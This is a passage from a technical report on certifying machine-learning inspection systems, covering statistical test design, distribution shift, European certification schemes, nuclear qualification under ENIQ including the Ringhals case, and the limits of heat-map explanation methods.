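At a significance level of 5 per cent, up to one in twenty inadequate networks will pass by luck. If a developer submits fourteen networks that all fall just short of the minimum, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent. The developer can then sell a passing network with an apparently valid test result.

The simplest remedy for repeated testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten attempts, each has to pass at 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent. To demonstrate a detection rate of at least 99 per cent, a system then has to detect 528 cracks without a miss, instead of 299.

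Schweighofer and colleagues also want a correction when one system has to meet several requirements, such as a minimum for each colour of paint. This is stricter than necessary if the certificate depends on passing every test. An inadequate system ought to fail at least one test, and its chance of passing that test is at most 5 per cent no matter how many others it takes. The correction matters when one success in several attempts is enough.

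A test result applies only to the parameters that the examiner tested, so a retrained network loses its certificate and has to be tested again. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to keep the overall risk across these repeated tests at 5 per cent. One is fixed sequence testing, in which the examiner tests each version at the full 5 per cent, but no later version can pass once one has failed, which is harsh on a developer who submits one poor update.

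The fallback procedure is less strict. If the developer plans five versions and assigns 1 per cent to each, the examiner tests the first at the 1 per cent level. Showing 99 per cent detection at that level takes 459 cracks with none missed. If the first version passes, its 1 per cent is added to the second version's, which is then tested at the 2 per cent level and needs only 390 cracks. If the first version fails, its 1 per cent is lost and the second is tested at the 1 per cent level.

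Both methods work only if developers report every attempt. A developer who fails at one certification body and applies to another without disclosing the failure is tested again at the full 5 per cent significance level. The catalogue's statistical methods cannot account for the earlier failure unless the bodies share their results.

### When conditions change

A test result also loses its value if the factory no longer resembles the one where the developer collected the samples. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have seen systems intended for all of Europe that developers had trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

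Schweighofer and colleagues give a limit on how much damage such a change can do. If *p* is the old distribution of inputs, *q* the new one and *f* the network, then

|errₚ(f) − err_q(f)| ≤ d(p, q),

where err is the average error and *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *p* and *q* give to any set of inputs. Suppose a person detector is wrong about 1 per cent of scenes, and the factory then introduces hooded suits that appear in 5 per cent of them. If nothing else changes, *d* is 0.05, and the error rate could rise to about 6 per cent. The network might also recognise every hooded worker. The formula gives only the worst case, which for a safety function is already unacceptable.

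The formula assumes that the correct answer for a given image stays the same. If the manufacturer decides to reject castings with smaller cracks than before, the correct answers for some images change, but monitoring the images would not reveal this because the images do not change.

After certification, the operator should ideally keep measuring the error rate, but somebody must then establish the correct answers, which is often the expensive work that the network was supposed to replace. The operator can instead compare new images with the test images and raise an alarm when they differ. Some differences are harmless. If the factory paints more parts red, for example, the images change, but the system still meets its required minimum as long as it is good enough on each colour. After an alarm, the operator can establish the correct answers for a small sample of new images to check whether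 performance has fallen.

The catalogue adds a separate test for unusual inputs. The developer defines abnormal situations in advance, collects samples of each, and shows that the system recognises them as abnormal and switches to a safe response. For the robot camera, these might include a dirty lens or a hall full of steam.

### What the catalogue uses explanations for

Explainability is one of thirteen sections in the catalogue's functional requirements. Developers should apply explanation methods while they build the model, mainly to find ways it could fail and to detect data leakage, in which information the network should not have contaminates its training. Schweighofer and colleagues do not see these methods as a way to directly increase trust in a model's predictions.

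Their reason is that they know of no current method that can establish that a model relies on the correct features of an image, though a method may show that it relies on incorrect ones, such as a watermark. Suppose a developer photographed cracked castings in a laboratory and sound ones on the production line. A heat map that highlights the laboratory bench would show that the network has learned to recognise the room. The examiner would then have to disregard even a perfect test result and demand new photographs.

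In such a case the explanation is meaningful evidence that the system is safe. A heat map that highlights the crack is much weaker evidence, because the examiner still needs 299 cracks to support a claim of 99 per cent detection.

Schweighofer and colleagues list two explainability mistakes they have found in audits. One is trusting a model too much because an explanation shows it focusing on the centre of the object.

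Developers should use uncertainty estimation, not explanations, to show users how far they can trust a particular prediction. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and see whether they agree. An examiner can test such an estimate by checking whether the predictions it marks as uncertain are wrong more often than the rest. The catalogue requires an evaluation of this kind and a plan for what the system does when uncertainty is high.

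Explanations can also help people understand the data. One method uses a language model to describe the differences between two sets of images. A developer could use it to compare the images a network got right with those it got wrong, and might learn that most of the failures show wet floors. The examiner would then have a reason to test wet floors separately.

### How other schemes treat explainability

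The other published schemes give explanations a more formal role than TÜV AUSTRIA's approach does, but none sets a minimum score for all systems.

| Scheme | Is explainability required? | Is there a score? | Can a poor result fail the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue | Developers should use explanation methods during development | No published pass mark | Indirectly, by exposing a fault or invalidating a test |
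| Bureau Veritas guidelines | Recommended | Yes, with a threshold that the provider chooses | No explicit rule |
| Swiss scheme | Yes, as part of transparency | No published pass mark | No published rule |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Only if transparency matters enough for the application | Yes, where possible, with targets that the applicant chooses | Not automatically |

Bureau Veritas gives SHAP as an example under explainability, and lists interpretability, or how well people understand the outputs, separately. SHAP produces explanations but does not measure how good they are. A provider would have to devise a measure, such as the share of the SHAP values that falls on the ship in the picture, and decide what share is acceptable. Bureau Veritas reserves the right to reject the acceptance criteria an operator sets for a system in use, and gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as an example it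 might consider insufficient. If the operator included an explainability threshold in those criteria, Bureau Veritas could reject that too.

The first version of the Swiss scheme contains 29 objectives for transparency and 44 for reliability, according to Billeter and colleagues, and the two groups require different kinds of evidence. Denzel and colleagues demonstrate the objectives on a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. For transparency, the developer identifies who needs explanations, documents the criteria for those explanations and justifies a choice of methods, here SHAP and a type of activation map. Denzel and colleagues show the SHAP map of one malignant melanoma and conclude that the values "seem to support" what doctors look for, but they do not state what result would have counted as a failure.

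The reliability test adds noise and brightness changes to the test images, runs 1,000 simulations at each level and reports the accuracy with a 95 per cent confidence interval. A developer can compare these figures with a target. With the strongest combination of disturbances, the accuracy is 0.675 ± 0.35, so the interval extends above 100 per cent. The calculation needs more work, but a reader can see that it went wrong, which would not be possible with the single heat map.

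The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems goes furthest in testing explanations. Its *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) divides trustworthiness into six dimensions, including transparency and reliability. The assessment begins with a rating of how much damage a failure in each dimension could cause. The assessor can skip any dimension rated "low", but reliability can never be rated low. A developer could avoid the explainability requirements by showing that a lack of transparency would do little harm. That would be difficult for the robot camera. The guideline gives pedestrian detection in a driverless car as a case where experts may need to trace the system's decisions closely after an accident.

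If transparency matters, the developer has to test the explanations as well as the network. The explanations should stay similar for similar images and reflect how the network behaves, including its errors. When someone distorts an image, both the network's confidence and the strength of the heat map should fall. The developer can also study whether people with the same qualifications as the intended users understand the explanations.

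One of the suggested tests checks whether a heat map highlights the parts of an image that people consider relevant, which comes close to the first mistake on TÜV AUSTRIA's list. If a network has learned to recognise the laboratory bench instead of the crack, a faithful heat map will highlight the bench and fail, while a misleading one that highlights the crack will pass. The assessor would have to compare the result with those of the faithfulness tests to tell whether the network or the explanation is at fault.

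The applicant chooses and must justify the target values, because Poretschkin and colleagues want the catalogue to suit every kind of application. If an explanation misses its targets, the assessor records the discrepancy and weighs it against the other results, first within the transparency dimension and then across all dimensions. An assessor could therefore find that a network's explanations are unreliable and still judge the system trustworthy because of its detection rate.

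## How nuclear inspection bodies qualify machine learning

A foundry could eventually collect 299 cracked castings for a statistical test, but a nuclear plant cannot wait for its welds to crack. It has to buy test pieces that copy part of the plant and contain artificial flaws. Realistic test pieces are expensive and slow to make. To show 95 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence, a plant would need 59 flaws of each type, and the inspection would have to find them all. Gandossi and Simola quote ENIQ's conclusion that trials on test pieces alone are normally not enough to make a convincing case.

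European qualification bodies accept a written argument, called the technical justification, in place of many of the test pieces. Examiners already require less testing when they are given one kind of explanation, physical reasoning. An explanation of a neural network might in principle also reduce the testing required.

### How physical reasoning replaces test pieces

The plant operator first specifies the component to be inspected, the detection rate the inspection has to achieve, and the types, sizes, positions and orientations of the flaws it has to find. ENIQ considers qualification impossible if nobody can say which flaws to expect. Engineers can usually predict the flaws in a weld because they know how particular kinds of crack form and grow.

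The technical justification then identifies the "essential parameters", the features of the equipment, component and flaws that significantly affect the result, and gives the range within which each may vary. Physical reasoning helps determine which cases within these ranges the test pieces must cover. Suppose cracks return less sound to the probe when they are smaller or tilted further away from the beam. If the inspection finds the smallest and most tilted crack on the operator's list, it should also find the larger and less tilted ones, so the test pieces need to contain only the worst cases.

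The argument has to fit the inspection method. Time-of-flight diffraction, an ultrasonic method, detects the weak waves that spread from the tips of a crack. Gandossi and Simola point out that this can make a large buried crack harder to find than a small one, because the large crack's tip may lie closer to the surface. Engineers can also use mathematical models to extend results from simple test pieces to the real component, but ENIQ wants them to validate each model under the conditions of the particular inspection.

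ENIQ's methodology allows two kinds of practical trial. ENIQ prefers open trials for testing a procedure and its equipment. In an open trial, the inspectors may know where the flaws are, but they must fully explain and justify their results to the qualification body. ENIQ suggests asking for this explanation before telling them the flaws' true positions and sizes. A blind trial tests whether people, equipment and procedure work together when the inspectors do not know where the flaws are. Blind trials require continuous supervision, and no data may leave the site. ENIQ advises particular care with equipment that has an electronic memory.

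The qualification body decides case by case how much to rely on the argument and how much on the trials. *Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the European Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2005) notes that the methodology gives no explicit guidance on how to weigh the two. The methodology's fifth edition, dated April 2026, still leaves this to judgement.

### What changes for a neural network

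ENIQ published its guidance on machine learning, Recommended Practice 13 (RP13), in 2021. The new edition of the methodology adds RP13 to its list of recommended practices but contains no further rules on the subject.

RP13 keeps the combination of justification and trials. The evidence a developer must provide depends on which of the four uses the network is for. If the network selects areas for a person to examine, the qualification concentrates on whether it detects flaws and marks them in the right place. If it works alone, it must also identify the kind of flaw and measure its size. ENIQ wants all four uses qualified, but a 2022 technical brief from EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, lists uses that need no qualification, such as helping a plant operator review an inspection company's results.

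For machine learning, the evidence relies less on physics and more on experiments. The developer describes the training data in enough detail for the qualification body to judge whether the data cover the required flaws, include enough harmless signals and are free of harmful bias. The developer also discloses any simulated or artificially varied data, and estimates how much the network's performance depends on its particular training data, for example by training several versions on different parts of the data and comparing them.

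ENIQ recommends a single blind trial instead of an open trial for the procedure and a blind one for the operator, reasoning that this division matters less when a network does much of the operator's work. The qualification body designs and controls the test data and uses them only for testing. It might require the network to find every flaw at or above the target size and to keep its sizing errors within set limits. It can also include smaller flaws, which the network may miss without failing, to see how much margin there is. If the network has already worked in a similar setting and the incoming data have not changed, the body may be able to skip the trial.

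The trial still includes flaws that are hard to detect for physical reasons, but a network can also miss a flaw that a human inspector would see easily. ENIQ therefore suggests that flaw types that were rare in the training data may count as worst cases too. This makes physical reasoning a weaker substitute for tests, because an examiner can work out from physics which crack returns the weakest echo, but has to study the training data to find out which cracks are rare in it. ENIQ accepts that a network may need additional test flaws, though it hopes the single trial will save some test pieces.

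### Whether ENIQ asks for an explanation

RP13 requires enough evidence to understand how the influential parameters affect a network's decisions, but it does not go further and require anyone to explain those decisions. The influential parameters include the choice of algorithm and the training data, so a developer could meet the requirement by changing the data, retraining and measuring the difference. ENIQ does not expect the developer to define and justify every parameter of such a complex system. An appendix describes decision trees as easy to interpret, but ENIQ does not make qualification easier for developers who choose one.

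The general methodology seems to demand more than RP13. An inspection procedure is unsuitable for qualification unless it sets out every decision step in a "clear, logical and traceable manner", and nobody could write out the steps of a deep network in this way. The methodology's 2026 edition keeps this rule and lists RP13 without explaining how the two fit together.

ENIQ's requirement for written steps is compatible with a frozen network if the rule is judged by its purpose. ENIQ wants written steps because the result might otherwise depend too much on one expert's experience, and a frozen network gives the same result whoever runs it. But written steps also let an examiner find a mistake in the reasoning before any trial, which a frozen network does not allow.

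ENIQ's requirement to explain results in full detail applies to open trials. A plant that follows RP13, with a single blind trial and no open one, may therefore have to explain less about a network's results than about those of a conventional procedure.

Lloyd's Register lists explainability among the considerations that machine learning brings to inspection, along with data quality, validation, cybersecurity and human oversight. Its guidance note is only advice, so an inspection company that follows it must still pass any trial the rules require.

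### The first qualified inspection, at Ringhals

In June 2025 a neural network analysed data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection for the first time, according to Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025). The Finnish company Trueflaw developed the system with EPRI. Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) issued the qualification. Energy Central identifies the reactor as Ringhals Unit 3, which Vattenfall operates. Swedish regulations, as quoted in Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E*, require qualified systems for inspecting reactor pressure vessels.

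The inspection covered the places where metal tubes pass through the thick steel lid of the reactor. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), a lid has 60 to 80 of these tubes, and the recordings from one lid would stretch for about four miles, of which the signs of a problem might take up a quarter of an inch. Analysts review the data in shifts around the clock while the reactor is out of service, so fatigue is a serious concern.

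EPRI's 2022 brief outlines a way to qualify a learned system that flags regions for an analyst to review. The developer freezes the network and gives it to the qualification body, which runs it on recordings from test pieces and checks whether it flags every region with a flaw. If it misses one, the system fails the examination, because an analyst who saw only the flagged regions could not find that flaw. Otherwise, the analyst reviews the flagged regions, and the body grades the analyst's final decisions.

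EPRI tested this on more than five times the data that a US procedure qualification normally requires. The network flagged all the flawed regions, but it also flagged between 13 and 59 per cent of the data, which EPRI attributes to the test pieces having far more flaws than a real reactor lid. Finding every flaw is weaker evidence when so much is flagged, because a program that flagged everything would find them all too. A 2022 field trial at a US plant was more informative because the network flagged only about 2 per cent of the data from 78 tubes (463 feet out of 4.4 miles), and the flagged parts included every relevant location that the conventional inspection had reported.

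For the Swedish qualification, developers trained the network on recordings from cancelled or decommissioned components, with artificially inserted flaws to add variety. Ringhals had no test pieces, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and SQC approved them after reviewing the technical details. EPRI Journal describes an open and a blind stage, rather than the single trial in RP13. In the blind stage, the network had to find every flaw before the analysts could look at any data. It found them all, and every analyst who then took the test with its help passed.

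Neither Trueflaw nor EPRI Journal mentions an explanation of the network as part of the evidence. They also omit the number of flaws in the trial, the number of false alarms and the contents of the technical justification, so outsiders cannot calculate how strong the result was.

Under SQC's general rules, set out in *Qualification Process* (Hjern, 2022), a trial of a procedure should normally include at least ten flaws. The procedure must detect every flaw at or above the target size, and the number of false alarms may not exceed 20 per cent of the number of flaws. Human inspectors tested on ten or more flaws need to find only 80 per cent, provided they miss none that is too deep for the component to tolerate. SQC held the Ringhals network to the stricter standard for procedures by requiring 100 per cent detection.

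Detecting ten flaws out of ten would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a system finds at least 74 per cent of such flaws. If the Ringhals trial was close to this minimum size, much of SQC's confidence must have come from the technical justification. SQC reviews that document's physical reasoning, modelling, experiments and measurement uncertainty, among other subjects, and uses it to judge whether an inspection will work on flaws that the test pieces do not contain.

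The analysts at Ringhals made the final decision on every flagged area and had access to the rest of the data. At first they did not trust the network and checked everything themselves. According to EPRI Journal, they became confident within several days that it was missing nothing, and they used it fully from the start of the next outage.

The analysts gained confidence in the network by comparing its results with their own, without needing an account of how it worked. This comparison is limited evidence about misses, because if a reactor lid has no cracks, even a complete check of a useless network's results will find no missed cracks. EPRI Journal does not report how many real cracks the analysts found in those days. The blind trial gives better evidence about misses, because the examiners knew there were flaws to find.

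### Tests for the US regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has sponsored tests of commercial neural networks. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (2025), Elen, Prowant and colleagues ran a Trueflaw model on recordings from welds that join pipes of different metals, a different application from the reactor lid at Ringhals. Most of the test flaws were cracks that engineers made by repeated heating and cooling.

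The April 2025 version found 92.5 per cent of the flaws and missed three, which implies that there were 40. Its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 0.44, so it raised about 47 false alarms alongside 37 detections. SQC's rule would allow eight false alarms for 40 flaws, so an inspector who accepted everything the network reported would fail. A system like this needs someone to sort its reports, and the final result depends on how well that person does it.

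Elen also reports, in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, that a newer version detected flaws better, finding all of them, but raised more false alarms. ENIQ treats a rise in false alarms as a warning that a network may soon miss cracks. The two findings do not conflict, because ENIQ is concerned with one frozen version whose input changes. A plant that installs a new version has to establish its normal false alarm rate before it can treat a rise as a warning.

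Elen and colleagues also tested a network trained on a single steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 30 per cent as deep as the plate was thick. The 480 test images came from a pipe section with three real fatigue cracks, one of which went through 66 per cent of the wall. The network classified every image as sound, including all 128 that showed a crack. Its accuracy was still 73 per cent, because the other 352 images were sound. On another pipe section, with both saw cuts and fatigue cracks, a network trained on the same plate recognised 262 of 270 flaw images and raised no false alarms.

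An argument from depth alone would have failed here, because it would have treated a 30 per cent cut as a harder case than the 66 per cent crack. Depth may not have been the only difference, since one crack lay inside the weld and another along its edge. Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli (2024), in *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects*, found that a network's accuracy was low for small flaws and for flaws inside the weld, and they identify the type, size and location of a flaw as critical to performance. An examiner who wants a few flaws to represent the rest therefore needs to know which of these differences affect the particular network's performance.

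These results did not depend on explainability methods, which Elen and colleagues list under future work, along with better training data and further statistical measures.

### How many trials a justification is worth

ENIQ leaves experts to judge the value of a technical justification. Gandossi and Simola propose a way to express that judgement as a number, so that others can see and dispute it. They use Bayesian statistics, which represents beliefs about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and updates it as evidence arrives.

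The unknown quantity is *p*, the probability that the inspection detects a flaw of a given kind. The examiner starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* detections and *f* misses, the examiner's belief follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *f*. If there are *n* detections and no misses, the probability that *p* is at least 0.9 is

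P(p ≥ 0.9) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹.

With 28 detections out of 28, the Bayesian probability that the detection rate is at least 90 per cent is about 0.953, which is enough to meet a 95 per cent threshold. The classical test needs 29 out of 29 because it does not use a prior.

Gandossi and Simola then treat the technical justification as a set of earlier trials. If the experts decide that the justification is worth ten successful trials, the examiner adds ten to the number of detections, and detecting 18 real flaws is enough. Without the added ten, 18 detections would give only about 86 per cent belief that the detection rate is at least 90 per cent.

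A justification can also count against an inspection. In one version of the model, the experts decide how many trials the document is worth and also score how well it supports detection. A document worth 30 trials with a score of 91.5 per cent adds 27.45 successes and 2.55 failures. The inspection then has to find 45 flaws out of 45 to reach a target that it could have reached with 28 and no justification at all. These are some of the examples Gandossi and Simola work through, all at 95 per cent belief:

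| Target detection rate | What the justification is worth | Flaws needed without it | Flaws needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90 per cent | 10 successes | 28 | 18 |
| At least 95 per cent | 27 successes | 58 | 31 |
| At least 80 per cent | 10 trials, score 93 per cent | 13 | 11 |
| At least 90 per cent | 30 trials, score 91.5 per cent | 28 | 45 |

Gandossi and Simola defend the last result by arguing that anyone who doubts the evidence that much should not set such a high target. But they admit that experts can hardly tell a score of 95 per cent from one of 99 per cent, and a small difference can considerably change the number of test pieces. They therefore offer another version in which a justification adds only successes, unless it reveals a basic limitation of the inspection. This version is easier to use, but a developer gains from any document that does not explicitly state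 a problem.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and the 2007 report contains no detailed rules for choosing them. The sum also assumes that the justification and the trials are independent. If a mistake in the justification leads the qualification body to choose test flaws that are too easy to find, the inspection may pass the trial because of that mistake, which then counts in its favour twice.

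The model also quantifies how much evidence worst-case flaws provide. If the examiner assumes only that all other flaws are at least as easy to detect as the worst ones, finding ten worst-case flaws out of ten gives about as much confidence as finding 20 average flaws out of 20. Physics supports that assumption in conventional inspection, but the saw-cut experiment shows that an apparently reasonable ranking of flaws by difficulty can fail badly for a network.

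### What an explanation would need to earn credit

An explanation of how a network works could count as evidence if it showed which flaws are hardest for the network to detect. EPRI reports that developers trained the reactor-lid network to recognise arc-shaped echoes from the tips of cracks and disturbances in a wave that travels just below the surface. The network might still have learned to rely on something else, such as an accidental feature of the recordings. If the developer could show that it relies on the echoes and wave disturbances, engineers could again use physics to work out which cracks produce the weakest ones, and the qualification body could include those cracks in the trial as worst cases.

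To show this, the developer would have to change the signs and observe the result. Engineers can already insert artificial flaws into recordings, so they could weaken the tip echo step by step while leaving everything else unchanged. If the explanation is correct, the network should stop flagging the crack when the echo falls to about the predicted strength. Changes to parts of the recording that supposedly don't matter should not affect its output. A heat map that highlights the echo would not be enough, because it does not show when detection will fail.

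The qualification body could then adapt ENIQ's practice of asking inspectors to explain their results before they learn the answers. The body would choose a new set of flaws and keep them secret until the developer had committed to a rule for predicting which ones the network will detect. The developer would then put its predictions in writing, and the body would run the network. ENIQ's condition for mathematical models would also apply, so success on pipe welds would not validate the explanation for a reactor lid.

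Wrong predictions would have to count against the developer. If an explanation can only add successes, every developer will submit one, and the examiner will learn little from receiving it. In the version of Gandossi and Simola's model that also counts failures, a poor explanation could increase the number of test pieces, so a developer would have a reason not to submit it.

The examiner would also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the developer correctly predicts that the network will detect ten new flaws, those detections already count as ten trials, and would count just as much without an explanation. The explanation deserves additional credit only if it gives the examiner good reason to draw conclusions about untested flaws, as physical reasoning does when it justifies testing a small, tilted crack in place of all the larger and straighter ones.

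## How explanation methods work and whether they reveal faulty models

Feature attribution methods, the best-known way of explaining a network, do not predict which flaws it will miss. An examiner could still use their scores to check whether a network relies on a wrong cue, such as a mark that happens to appear on most scans of cracked welds. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a network can reach high accuracy through a shortcut without learning a valid way to solve the task.

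### Gradient heat maps

The simplest heat map uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for "crack" would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A computer calculates the gradient for every pixel and colours the pixels with large values.

The gradient can overlook a pixel that matters. Imagine that the crack score rises with the brightness of an echo, reaches its maximum at half brightness and then stays there. At full brightness a small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero, although the echo caused the detection. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank scan, brightening it step by step into the real one, and adding up the gradients along the way:

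attribution = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

Here *x* is the real scan, x̄ is the blank scan, *S* is the crack score and α is the fraction of the way from blank to real. In the example, the method now attributes the full rise in the score to the echo. Two other variants are SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network.

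Grad-CAM works with a late layer of the network, where the scan has become a set of coarse grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the scan. *Advancing Welding Defect Detection in Maritime Operations via Adapt-WeldNet* (2025), which applies Grad-CAM and LIME to a weld defect classifier, gives the formula

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), with αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

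where Aᵏ is the *k*th feature map, *y* the crack score, *Z* the number of cells in the grid, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The weight αₖ is the average effect of that feature map on the score.

For instance, one feature map might have the value 5 at the tip of a crack and a weight of 0.6, while another has the value 4 at the back wall of the pipe and a weight of −0.2. The heat map is 3 at the crack tip and 0 at the back wall, because the method replaces the negative value −0.8 with zero. Software stretches the coarse grid over the whole scan, so the bright patch can be much larger than the echo.

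### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP do not need access to the inside of a network. They hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe both as ways of fitting a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one input. To explain why the network reported a crack, LIME

1. divides the scan into regions;
2. makes many copies of the scan with different regions blanked out;
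3. runs the network on every copy;
4. fits a linear formula that predicts the crack score from which regions are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original;
5. reports the coefficients of the formula as the scores of the regions.

LIME chooses the formula *g* that minimises Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g). Here *f* is the network, x′ is an altered copy of the input, π(x′) is that copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas.

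SHAP gives each region its Shapley value, the fair share from game theory that also appeared in the checklist for grading AI methods. For region *i* out of *n*, this is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set *S* of other regions, and *v*(*S*) is the crack score when only the regions in *S* are visible. The second bracket is what region *i* adds to that set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of revealing the regions in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

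A scan with only two regions shows how this works. One contains the echo from a crack tip and the other a band of noise from the scanner:

| Visible regions | Crack score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Echo only | 0.5 |
| Noise band only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the echo appears first, it raises the score by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and if it appears second, by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The noise band adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the scores for the full scan and the blank one. Slack and colleagues call this property local accuracy.

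LIME can give different numbers for the same scan. If it gives almost no weight to the completely blank copy, the formula that fits the other three copies has coefficients of 0.6 for the echo and 0.4 for the noise band. Both methods rank the echo first, and either result should lead an examiner to ask why the network relies on scanner noise to find a crack.

An exact Shapley calculation needs a score for every combination of regions, and 50 regions have more than 10¹⁵ combinations. The usual version, Kernel SHAP, therefore scores only a sample of them and fits a linear formula as LIME does, but with weights taken from game theory.

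### What a heat map of a weld scan leaves out

A heat map that is bright over the crack tip shows an examiner which part of the image the network used, but not which property of the echo. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, point out that a highlighted area does not show whether an object's form or texture mattered. In an echo, the property could be strength, arrival time, shape or the sharpness of the edges. The difference matters to the examiner because a network that relies on strength may miss cracks tilted away from the probe, while one that relies on arrival time may fail on a pipe of different thickness. The network that learned from saw cuts in a steel plate and then missed all 128 images of fatigue cracks could have produced heat maps that covered the saw cuts perfectly.

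Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a case like this in industrial inspection. They studied a simple detector that reports a defect if a picture of a product differs enough from pictures of sound ones. It performed well on five kinds of product, including bottles and pills. They explained its decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the model to divide the output among the pixels. Most of the relevance fell on the defects, but some fell on the background.

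Kauffmann and colleagues then divided the relevance by spatial frequency as well as by position. Much of the unexplained relevance came from high frequencies, which correspond to fine detail and grain. To see if this mattered, the researchers replaced the image-shrinking software with a better version that smooths the pictures. The detector then missed 26 per cent of defective products, up from 4 per cent, although image quality had improved. The F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that uses a neural network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. After the researchers added a blur at the input of the simple detector, its F1 score was 0.94 with the old software and 0.93 with the new.

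The explanation revealed a real weakness here and suggested a repair, but this required a method built to separate frequencies. An examiner who saw only the ordinary heat map would have seen most of the colour in the right place.

### Whether a heat map depends on what the network learned

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, to destroy what it had learned. They then compared the new heat maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels and did no better than guessing on new images.

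Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed when the weights were randomised. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several groups of layers, although the signed scores no longer correlated with the originals. A reviewer who judged these maps by eye could have accepted an explanation of a network with randomised weights.

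*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results of these sanity checks depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. A developer who wants to rely on such a check should therefore run it on weld scans.

A method that passes the check may still be unable to identify a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 9,600 pictures. For one group of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so that it predicted the answer in most cases. For a second group they put the watermark on half of the pictures of each animal, and for a third they used no watermark.

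The networks in the first group learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. But the heat maps highlighted the watermark in all three groups, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in a picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the methods gave to that area, while the network's group explained at most 3 per cent.

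This result covers integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP, two forms of LRP and an older method, but not Grad-CAM or LIME. It casts doubt on a famous success of explanation methods, in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses and researchers concluded that the network relied on it. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and found that a bright watermark appears in the heat map whether or not the network relies on it. In its catalogue, TÜV AUSTRIA assumes that explanations may at least show when a model relies on an incorrect feature such as a watermark. On this evidence, a heat map can only suggest such reliance, and someone has to change the watermark and measure the effect to confirm it.

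### Heat maps of wafers and welds

The same doubts apply to industrial images. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) examined networks that classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, using about 173,000 labelled wafer maps. Two convolutional networks reached about 0.90 in balanced accuracy, a measure that counts every type of pattern equally. But the rank correlations between their Grad-CAM heat maps and the defect positions were 0.037 and 0.015, no different from chance. One network's heat maps had nearly the same bright blob in the upper left corner for every wafer.

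A third network, a vision transformer, produced its explanations with attention rollout, which follows the weights that control how information passes between parts of the image. Its correlation was 0.318, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.80, so an examiner who chose between the networks by their heat maps would have picked a less accurate one.

A heat map that misses the defect is not necessarily wrong, because the network may really rely on something else. To check this, Jia and colleagues used the deletion test. They removed pixels in the order in which the heat map ranked them, and recorded the network's confidence *P* in its original answer *c*:

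deletion score = ∫₀¹ P(c | image without its top fraction f) df.

If the map ranks the right pixels first, confidence collapses early and the score is low. The result depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels:

| Network and method | Pixels set to zero | Pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
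| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

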